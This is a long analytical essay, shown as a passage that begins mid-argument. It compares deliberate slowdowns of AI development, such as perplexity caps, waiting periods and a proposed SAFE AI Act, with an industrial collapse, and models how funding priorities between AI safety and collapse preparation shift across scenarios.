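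Two OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well before reinforcement learning but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of the strongest private models, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap (plausible range 16 to 34 months). Ivanov isn't sure the private models follow this pattern, and he treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve, since companies would put more effort into whatever the cap left out.

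*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. A developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text worse, and so would look weaker than it was. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI, and harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe.

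The third proposal would have legal force. On November 19, three members of the US House of Representatives, one of them a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, promising civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A fuller draft followed in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government agency, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The agency could also limit what goes into developing a model and require meaningful human oversight, which together would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models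 before any use, even internal.

The emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI will replace a company's human AI researchers before then.

### What each kind of delay preserves

All three proposals depend on things that would not survive a severe collapse. Altman and Brockman's limits require researchers who can tell whether people can still monitor the models. The measurements that Pachocki and Kaplan published are useful only if developers still keep comparable records. The SAFE AI Act needs a working agency and courts, and companies that obey them.

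| | Global industrial collapse | Agreed slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | Possibly billions of deaths | Few direct deaths, but a longer wait for any cures that AI brings |
| Safety researchers | Many dead or busy surviving | Still at work |
| Models to study | A few, on salvaged hardware | All existing models and perhaps some new ones |
| Checking the limits | Unnecessary at first, then perhaps impossible | Auditors, government evaluators and courts |
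| Length | Nobody chooses it | Governments and companies can extend it or end it |
| How it ends | Unplanned, possibly with a race | Gradually, if the limits loosen in steps |

The length of a delay is a poor guide to how much safety research gets done. Suppose there are 1,000 experienced alignment researchers. A two-year slowdown would give them 2,000 extra researcher-years of work with the best models available. Now suppose that a collapse delays advanced AI by ten years, that 900 of the researchers survive, and that society can spare a tenth of them from rebuilding. Those 90 would do 900 researcher-years of work over the decade, mostly on old models. The collapse would delay AI five times as long as the slowdown but allow less than half as much research.

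On the same assumptions, though, a two-week slowdown would add only about 38 researcher-years, so a mild collapse could produce more safety research than a token slowdown. A slowdown's advantage in safety research depends on people agreeing to one that lasts and on the researchers working on safety during it.

A slowdown can also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. People who favor a slowdown should take this into account. But a collapse would delay cures for longer, and would also take away the hospitals, drugs and food supply that keep people alive now.

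The strongest argument for a collapse as a way to delay AI is that it needs no agreement. A company could secretly break a promise about perplexity, but it couldn't train a large model without electricity. This advantage lasts only while the whole world is without industry. A regional collapse would slow the countries it hit while their rivals continued. After a global collapse, the limit would disappear wherever people first rebuilt a large power supply and chip industry, and there might be no inspectors to notice.

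Governments can also adjust a deliberate slowdown as they learn more. They could loosen the limits early if researchers found a reliable way to detect deception in a model, or keep them if researchers found worse problems. Nobody could adjust the length of a dark age after a collapse according to how alignment research was going. But political control carries its own risk, because a new government could lift the limits for reasons unrelated to safety.

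### The main objections to a slowdown

One objection is that the slowdowns companies offer are far too small. In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to develop the next one (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to Landymore (*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

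The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these steps would slow AI (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If every company had to wait 60 to 90 days from January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later, and nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low.

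The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the waiting period to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, although the driver needs to stop (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The comparison is fair if the edge is close and nobody can see it. Over six generations of models, 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. A waiting period would still give companies practice at holding back, and they could lengthen it later.

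Defection is a harder problem. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland agrees that a slowdown by the United States alone could not last long enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. But he still wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

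The disagreement is largely about how long alignment will take. If researchers are a year or two from solving it, a slowdown no longer than the American lead might be enough, and a deal with China would help but not be essential. If they are ten years away, that slowdown would end long before they finished. Amodei's objection is more convincing against a permanent one-sided pause than against Lifland's plan, which lets the United States resume development. Still, that plan would give up some of the lead with no guarantee of a deal.

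The other familiar worry is overhang, meaning that progress could jump when a limit ends. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would spend the time under a perplexity limit finding better training methods. Suppose a limit halves the speed of progress for two years, and companies then catch up completely within a few weeks. The limit would not have delayed the later, more dangerous models, although it would have given researchers more time with the earlier ones. Loosening the limit in steps would make each jump smaller. AI Impacts searched past technologies for a jump after a limit ended and found no good example. A collapse could also end in a jump, probably with fewer people working on safety.

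### Why reject a collapse even if it might lower the risk?

The most obvious reason to reject a plan to slow AI by causing a collapse is that it could starve billions of people, and most people need no further argument. But someone who gives great weight to future generations might reply that even a small improvement in humanity's long-term chances matters more than the lives of everyone now alive, so it also matters whether a collapse would improve those chances.

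Any claim that a collapse would improve those chances rests on guesses about recovery and the safety of the second attempt. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a collapse would lower existential risk by 5 percentage points, and a 40% chance that it would raise it by 5. The expected benefit is 1 point. If the chances were instead 45% and 55%, the expected result would be a loss of half a point. Nobody can estimate the effect of a global collapse on AI well enough to tell 60% from 45%, while the deaths would be much more certain. The collapse might also come after people had solved alignment, when it would almost always do harm.

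In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik considers whether a catastrophe might give people more time to reflect on dangerous technology. But he argues that faster progress has benefits too, because it helps people monitor new technology, makes societies less hostile, and leaves more people prosperous enough to think about such questions. He calls the net effect very unclear.

He also argues against supporting a catastrophe even if it would turn out to be good for the far future. Many people care deeply about preventing disasters, and supporting one would disregard what they value. He thinks people with different values do better by cooperating, so anyone who wants to improve the future should look for ways that others can also accept. A slowdown is an obvious candidate because people who fear extinction, people who fear losing their jobs and people who want to go on living can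 all support one, though they may disagree about its length.

Tomasik fears that a civilization that spread through space would create vastly more suffering. In a 2015 note, he wrote that he no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than AI, because some of those risks could cause complete extinction. But he still argues in his essay that people should never support a catastrophe. His argument is partly about prudence, so it would be weaker for someone who could act in secret and didn't care about cooperation. The objection to killing people would apply to that person just as strongly.

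Appearing to welcome a collapse could also make a deliberate slowdown harder to achieve. Rival companies and governments would have to agree to a slowdown of several years, and most of them already suspect one another's motives. Advocates who seemed willing to see billions die would have little chance of persuading them, and would make it easier to dismiss everyone else who wants to slow AI development.

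## What follows for how much priority each risk deserves?

AI safety probably deserves much more money in total than preparing for an industrial collapse. But hardly anyone has spent anything on such preparation, so the first few million dollars could do more good there than if added to AI safety budgets. Because the two risks are linked, it is less important to prevent a collapse that would come before the AI transition and more important to prevent one that would come after it.

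### Comparing them as separate risks

The main attempt to compare the two risks is a 2021 model by Denkenberger and colleagues, which estimates how much a dollar spent on reducing each would improve humanity's long-term future. They chose AI safety as the benchmark because people who work on existential risk generally rank AI as the greatest such risk, so a project that does about as much good per dollar as AI safety would have a strong claim to funding.

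The proposed preparation is cheap because it doesn't try to keep the power on. Protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and protecting grids worldwide about $100 billion, not counting defense against cyberattacks. A plan for living without industry would cost about $30 million. About $5 million of this would buy ten shortwave radio stations that can reach across oceans and 4,000 receivers that can print messages. About 80% of the world's people would then live within 40 kilometers of a receiver, a day's journey without motor vehicles. The rest would pay for government plans and for tested instructions on treating water, making hand tools and hitching a large animal to a car.

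The table shows the average estimates in the two versions of the model, one using the conference poll and the other using only Sandberg's inputs. The last row is the product of the first four.

| | Poll version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a global loss of industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Long-term potential lost in a collapse | 16% | 7% |
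| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 40% | 3% |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |
| Long-term potential saved | 0.48% | 0.004% |

The versions' estimates of the damage from a collapse differ by a factor of about two, but their estimates of how much damage preparation would prevent differ by a factor of 13.

The full model draws 32,000 combinations of inputs from wide ranges instead of multiplying averages, and also includes disasters that disable a tenth of the world's industry. In the table of results below, each ratio is the average good done by a dollar of preparation divided by the average for a dollar of AI safety. Each percentage is the modeled probability that preparation does more good.

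| Dollar spent on preparation | Poll version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next one, as of 2021 | 5,000 (over 99%) | 20 (99%) |
| The average one | 100 (95%) | 0.2 (76%) |
| The last one | 20 (88%) | 0.05 (50%) |

In Sandberg's version, the last dollar spent on preparation has an even chance of doing more good than a dollar spent on AI safety, but on average it does only a twentieth as much. The average for AI safety is higher because the estimates cover a wider range, including a small chance of doing enormous good. Denkenberger and colleagues trust the probabilities more than the averages, which depend heavily on unlikely extremes. But a funder who wants to do the most good on average should compare the averages. For the last dollar, that comparison favors AI safety in Sandberg's version and preparation in the other.

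Both versions strongly favor the first dollars spent on preparation. The result reversed only when the researchers set four inputs in Sandberg's version, or seven in the poll version, to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. Denkenberger works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of preparation, so it is reassuring that the result also holds with Sandberg's much less favorable inputs.

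But the result depends heavily on an assumption about diminishing returns. In the model, the value of the next dollar falls in proportion to the money already spent. By 2021 people had spent less than $100,000 directly on preparing for a loss of industry, while the model assumes $3 billion of spending on AI safety.

The $3 billion is a 2021 assumption, made before the current generation of AI. If spending on AI safety had since reached $6 billion, the same rule would halve the value of the next dollar. But the next dollar could also be more valuable now, because researchers can test alignment methods on powerful models and advanced AI looks much closer. The old ratios are therefore a poor guide to how to split funding in late 2026.

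### What the comparison leaves out

The model calculates the benefits of the two kinds of work separately. It applies the same loss of 16% or 7% whether a collapse comes before or after people build advanced AI. It doesn't separately estimate how dangerous a second attempt would be, or explicitly account for the chance that a civilization saved from collapse then fails its own AI transition.

In a comment on MacAskill's draft (*All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*), Ord suggested a simple way to allow for that last possibility. Let V be the expected value of a world that has come through the AI transition. If the transition carries a 10% existential risk, a world that still has to go through it is worth 0.9V, so saving the world from extinction just before the transition achieves 90% as much as saving it just afterwards. Ord thought this difference was modest but large enough to take into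 account. At a 50% risk, the world before the transition would be worth half as much as after it, and at 90%, a tenth as much.

The difference is much larger for a collapse than for extinction, because people who survive a collapse can try again. If each attempt carries a 10% AI risk and the chance of recovery is 95%, preventing a collapse before the transition gains 4.5 percentage points. Preventing one after a successful transition gains 14.5 points, more than three times as much.

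A single estimate of the damage, like the poll's 16%, has to average over both situations. It is also unclear what the 16% is a share of. Some respondents may have meant 16% of everything humanity could achieve, and others 16% of what it can expect to achieve after allowing for the risk from AI. If that risk is 50%, the second reading makes the loss only 8% of V.

Collapse risk also reduces the value of AI safety work, since a collapse could destroy the results before anyone used them. This effect is small if AI is close. If the risk of collapse is 0.3% a year, the chance of one within five years is about 1.5%, so AI safety work would lose at most about that share of its value. By contrast, a 10% AI risk removes more than two thirds of the value of preventing a collapse, if the collapse would come before the AI transition rather than after it.

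### How the priorities change from case to case

The next table compares cutting the chance of a collapse by a tenth with cutting the AI risk at the first attempt by a tenth. The gains are percentage-point increases in humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. In every case, the chance of a collapse is 0.3% a year until the transition and for 50 years after it, and the chance of recovery is 95%. These inputs are illustrative, and the table leaves out the cost of each cut and the deaths from a collapse.

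| Case | AI risk, first and second attempt | Years until AI | Gain from less collapse risk | Gain from less AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10%, 10% | 5 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| AI comes late | 10%, 10% | 50 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Second attempt riskier | 10%, 20% | 5 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Second attempt safer | 10%, 5% | 5 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Low AI risk | 1%, 1% | 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| High AI risk | 50%, 50% | 5 | 0.36 | 4.56 |
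| High risk, late AI, safer second attempt | 50%, 30% | 50 | −0.06 | 4.10 |

**Timing of the AI transition.** In the starting case, cutting the AI risk gains about five times as much as cutting the collapse risk. If AI is 50 years away, it gains about four times as much, so preventing a collapse deserves somewhat more priority. But this comparison assumes protection that lasts the whole century, and Denkenberger and colleagues expect theirs to last 20 to 25 years. Temporary protection is worth more if the AI transition comes early. Cutting the collapse risk by a tenth for only the next 25 years would gain about 0.07 points if AI were five years away, because most of those years would come after the transition. It would gain only about 0.02 points if AI were 50 years away, because the protection would end before the transition.

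If AI is five years away, about 98% of the gain from cutting collapse risk in the starting case comes from preventing collapses after the transition. MacAskill accordingly thinks that philanthropists have more reason than before to save some money for that period. One of his readers replied that aligned AI would probably create so much wealth that today's savings would matter little, and that a collapse could wipe them out anyway. Denkenberger and colleagues would spend most of the money within a few years, because a solar storm or a cyberattack could come at any time. Spending early makes more sense for radios and printed instructions, which cost little and last for decades, while waiting makes more sense for a $100 billion rebuilding of the world's grids, which advanced AI might make much cheaper.

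The timing of a collapse also affects which causes deserve attention. Another reader thinks superintelligent AI would almost certainly solve climate change, so a collapse caused by climate change would generally have to come before the transition. Nuclear weapons could remain dangerous for longer if several rival powers had advanced AI. MacAskill's argument therefore supports work on nuclear war more than work on climate change.

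**A safer or riskier second attempt.** Preventing a collapse matters more if the second attempt at developing AI would be more dangerous than the first. Cutting the AI risk is only three times as valuable as preventing a collapse if the second attempt is twice as dangerous, but about eight times as valuable if it is half as dangerous. Someone who expects rebuilders to cooperate badly and know little about alignment should therefore put more into preventing collapse than someone who expects them to be cautious and well informed.

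In the last row, preventing a collapse slightly lowers humanity's chances, because when a collapse comes early, a second attempt with a 30% risk replaces a first attempt with a 50% risk. This effect is far too small and uncertain to outweigh the certain harm of a collapse. But someone with these beliefs would have to justify preventing a collapse mainly by the lives it saves.

If the AI risk is only 1%, cutting it is almost as valuable as cutting the risk of collapse, which gives collapse prevention much more weight. If the AI risk is 50%, preventing a collapse becomes more valuable in absolute terms, because a collapse after a narrow success would force people to take a very dangerous step twice. But the value of AI safety rises much more, making a cut in AI risk about 13 times as valuable as a cut in collapse risk.

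A higher total risk does not always make it more urgent to reduce every risk, though people often assume it does. *Summary*, a forum digest of an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, explains why with a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk. In this model, halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20% a century, it raises the number of further centuries humanity can expect to survive from about 4 to 4.5. At 2%, it raises that number from 49 to 49.5. The gain is half a century either way because halving the larger risk saves more today, but later dangers would probably destroy much of what was saved.

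If AI risk comes mostly from a single transition, it differs from the risk in that model. Getting through the transition would remove much of the danger for good, so a high AI risk makes AI safety more valuable. But Thorstad's reasoning still applies to preventing a collapse before the transition, because a world saved from collapse would still face the AI risk later.

AI safety work also deserves priority only if people can change the risk. MacAskill points out that if alignment is bound to succeed or bound to fail, work on it achieves nothing. If, for illustration, the 10% risk consisted of an 8% chance that alignment is impossible and a 2% chance of a failure that good research could prevent, even perfect research could lower it by only 2 percentage points. One of MacAskill's readers concluded that if AI risk is low and nobody can change it, other global catastrophes become much more important,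 because they are the main things that could still ruin a good future.

### Is a cut of equal size the right comparison?

MacAskill's formula for repeated attempts also usually favors AI safety. When both risks are 10%, reducing AI risk by one percentage point is worth about ten times as much as reducing the risk of a setback by one point. Work on setbacks would take priority only if the chance of a setback exceeded about 91% with an AI risk of 10%, or 75% with an AI risk of 50%.

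One of MacAskill's readers suggested that it might be more natural to compare proportional cuts in risk, since doubling the resources for alignment research might remove a fixed share of the risk rather than a fixed amount, as asteroid defense might. The type of cut can considerably change how the two priorities compare. Suppose the AI risk is 10% and the chance of a setback is 50%. Reducing the AI risk by one percentage point is then 5.7 times as valuable as reducing the chance of a setback by one point, but if both are reduced by a tenth, the AI reduction is only 1.2 times as valuable.

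However, proportional cuts don't always help the case for preventing setbacks. They favor work on whichever risk is larger, since a tenth of a large risk is more than a tenth of a small one. With an AI risk of 50% and a 10% chance of a setback, they increase the advantage of AI safety from 3.6 times to 18 times.

Neither comparison includes cost, which could matter more than the factors they do include. Suppose cutting the AI risk by a tenth did five times as much good as cutting the collapse risk by a tenth, but cost 50 times as much. The same money would then do ten times as much good if spent on collapse. Nobody has reliable figures for what either cut would cost. The 2021 model is an attempt to estimate the good done per dollar, which is why its results can favor preparation even though Denkenberger and colleagues consider AI the more important risk.

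### Prevention, recovery and archives

Work on collapse can prevent it, help people survive and rebuild, or preserve knowledge that would make a second attempt at AI safer. Protecting power grids, stopping pandemics and avoiding war are forms of prevention. The radios and farming instructions would mostly help people survive and rebuild, although they could also keep a blackout from turning into a wider social breakdown.

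The danger of a second attempt at developing AI strengthens the case for preventing a collapse more than the case for rebuilding measures or safety archives, because prevention avoids that attempt. The other two help only if a collapse happens, and the AI risk affects their value differently. If the second attempt carries a 10% risk, using rebuilding measures to raise the chance of recovery from 95% to 96% improves the survivors' prospects by 0.9 percentage points. Using safety archives to lower the AI risk from 10% to 9% instead improves them by nearly the same amount, 0.95 points.

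If the second attempt has a 50% risk, raising the chance of recovery by a point is worth only 0.5 points, since half of the civilizations that recovered would fail anyway. Cutting the AI risk by a point is still worth 0.95 points. People who are pessimistic about a second attempt should therefore favor archives over measures that only speed up rebuilding. Rebuilding measures still help, though, because on these assumptions a better chance of recovery always improves humanity's chances, even in the case where preventing an early collapse slightly lowers them.

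Archives are also cheap enough to be worth making even if they will probably never be needed. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a century-long collapse after a successful transition, and that an archive would lower the risk of the next attempt from 20% to 19%. The archive would then improve humanity's overall chances by about 0.05 percentage points. Preventing a tenth of those collapses would gain about 0.12 points but could cost billions of dollars, whereas printing the archive might cost tens of thousands. The one-point reduction is a guess, though. An archive would also do nothing for people who starved in the collapse, and it could do harm if it taught people how to build AI.

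In a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik made a tentative case for preventing existential risks other than AI, because prevention avoids chaos that could lead to a reckless AI race. He said the same argument did not support recovery measures such as shelters and space colonies. These do not avoid that chaos, but they would help humanity survive to spread through space, where he fears it could cause suffering on a vast scale. He also worries that people with a good backup plan might take less care to avoid the disaster. By 2015 he no longer supported prevention either.

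He allows a possible exception for measures that also keep society stable during a catastrophe too small to threaten extinction. The radio network may qualify, because its first purpose would be to tell people that a plan exists and that they need not panic. Denkenberger and colleagues also considered moral hazard, which could raise or lower the risk. Governments might spend less on protecting their grids if they had a backup plan, but terrorists who wanted to destroy civilization might not attack if they thought it could survive. The researchers put the average effect at zero.

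People who expect the future to be good on the whole see recovery very differently, because for them the main benefit is helping humanity survive. MacAskill recommends secure refuges that could preserve advanced skills and working equipment through a global catastrophe, along with durable archives. He thinks these could make a second attempt shorter and less dangerous. The disagreement with Tomasik is mostly about whether a future full of people and other minds would contain too much suffering to be worth saving, and evidence about collapses can't settle that.

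Even in 2013, Tomasik thought it would be better to work on international cooperation over AI, or on global cooperation in general, than on prevention. Such work leads more directly to a safer AI transition, and he thought cooperation over AI attracted less money because it seemed a fringe concern. The second reason is weaker in late 2026, now that presidents and company leaders are negotiating over AI, but the first still holds.

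### Does the effect on AI justify work on nuclear war?

Two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum have debated nearly this question. One of them, Vasco Grilo, estimated the chance of nuclear war causing human extinction at about 6 in a trillion per year over the next few decades. He concluded that people who want to reduce extinction risk should concentrate on AI, and that projects to reduce deaths from nuclear war should be judged on ordinary costs and benefits.

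A commenter thought the estimate was wildly overconfident, arguing that to justify a probability that low, someone would need to be able to make about 170 billion such predictions and be wrong only once. Grilo replied that a subject can be hard to model without being dangerous.

The researcher Carl Shulman, in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, agreed that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but thought Grilo had left out most of the existential risk. A war could end international cooperation, damage liberal democracy, and lead governments to release biological weapons. His example was a war that largely destroyed Russia and the NATO economies, along with their chip supply, and left China to dominate the world as advanced AI arrived. He thought this would greatly increase the chance that one dictator's values became permanent.

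That example is a regional collapse, and the two versions of the 2021 model give different estimates of how much such events matter. In the poll version, preparing for the loss of a tenth of the world's industry is about as valuable for the long-term future as preparing for a global loss, because the smaller disaster is so much more likely. In Sandberg's version, preparing for the smaller loss is only about one-thirtieth as valuable. Neither version includes the possibility that a regional collapse could determine who builds advanced AI, which could make it more dangerous than we would expect from its size.

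Grilo replied that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best ways to limit the direct damage from nuclear war were also the best ways to limit its effects on AI. He argued that anyone worried about permanent dictatorship should look for the best ways to prevent it, which would probably be influencing AI itself or promoting democracy in China. He guessed that most of the risk of permanent dictatorship doesn't involve a major catastrophe, and wrote that he would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to a permanent AI dictatorship this century were below 1 in 100 million. Shulman did not consider such an outcome remote if the Chinese Communist Party led the development of advanced AI.

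In practice, the two men are much closer than this suggests. Shulman wrote that he had favored adding less than 1% as much to nuclear work unrelated to AI as to AI work, because the risks from AI were larger, closer, more neglected and easier to reduce. He thought that a nuclear project good enough to be competitive for its benefits to future generations would also look superb as a way to save people alive today, and that saving those people should be most of the reason to fund it. He considered such projects extremely scarce.

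Grilo's reply is convincing about how to spend the next dollar, but it doesn't show that the indirect effects are small. Better AI governance could do little about the politics of AI after a war had destroyed the governments that agreed to it. If someone found a cheap, reliable way to make nuclear war less likely, its effect on AI would be another good reason to fund it.

Grilo also based his preference for AI on spending. He estimated that the world spends about $4 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, nearly all of it from governments, compared with about $80 million on AI safety research in 2023. Another reader objected that the nuclear figure was a guess and that charities can do things governments won't pay for, such as challenging those governments' nuclear policies. The AI figure left out spending by AI companies. A small grant for nuclear policy could therefore do a lot of good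 even though total nuclear spending is high, but the totals can't show whether it would do more than a grant for AI safety.

Shulman's argument applies mainly to preventing war. He thought it applied less to protecting neutral countries from nuclear winter, and Grilo agreed, arguing that poor countries have too little influence over advanced technology for their survival to change its course. That is plausible if some of today's AI powers remain intact. But if a war ended industry throughout the Northern Hemisphere, neutral countries in the south might lead the recovery and eventually build advanced AI. Helping those countries feed their people and keep their governments stable could then affect the second attempt to develop AI at least as much as anything done in Washington or Beijing.
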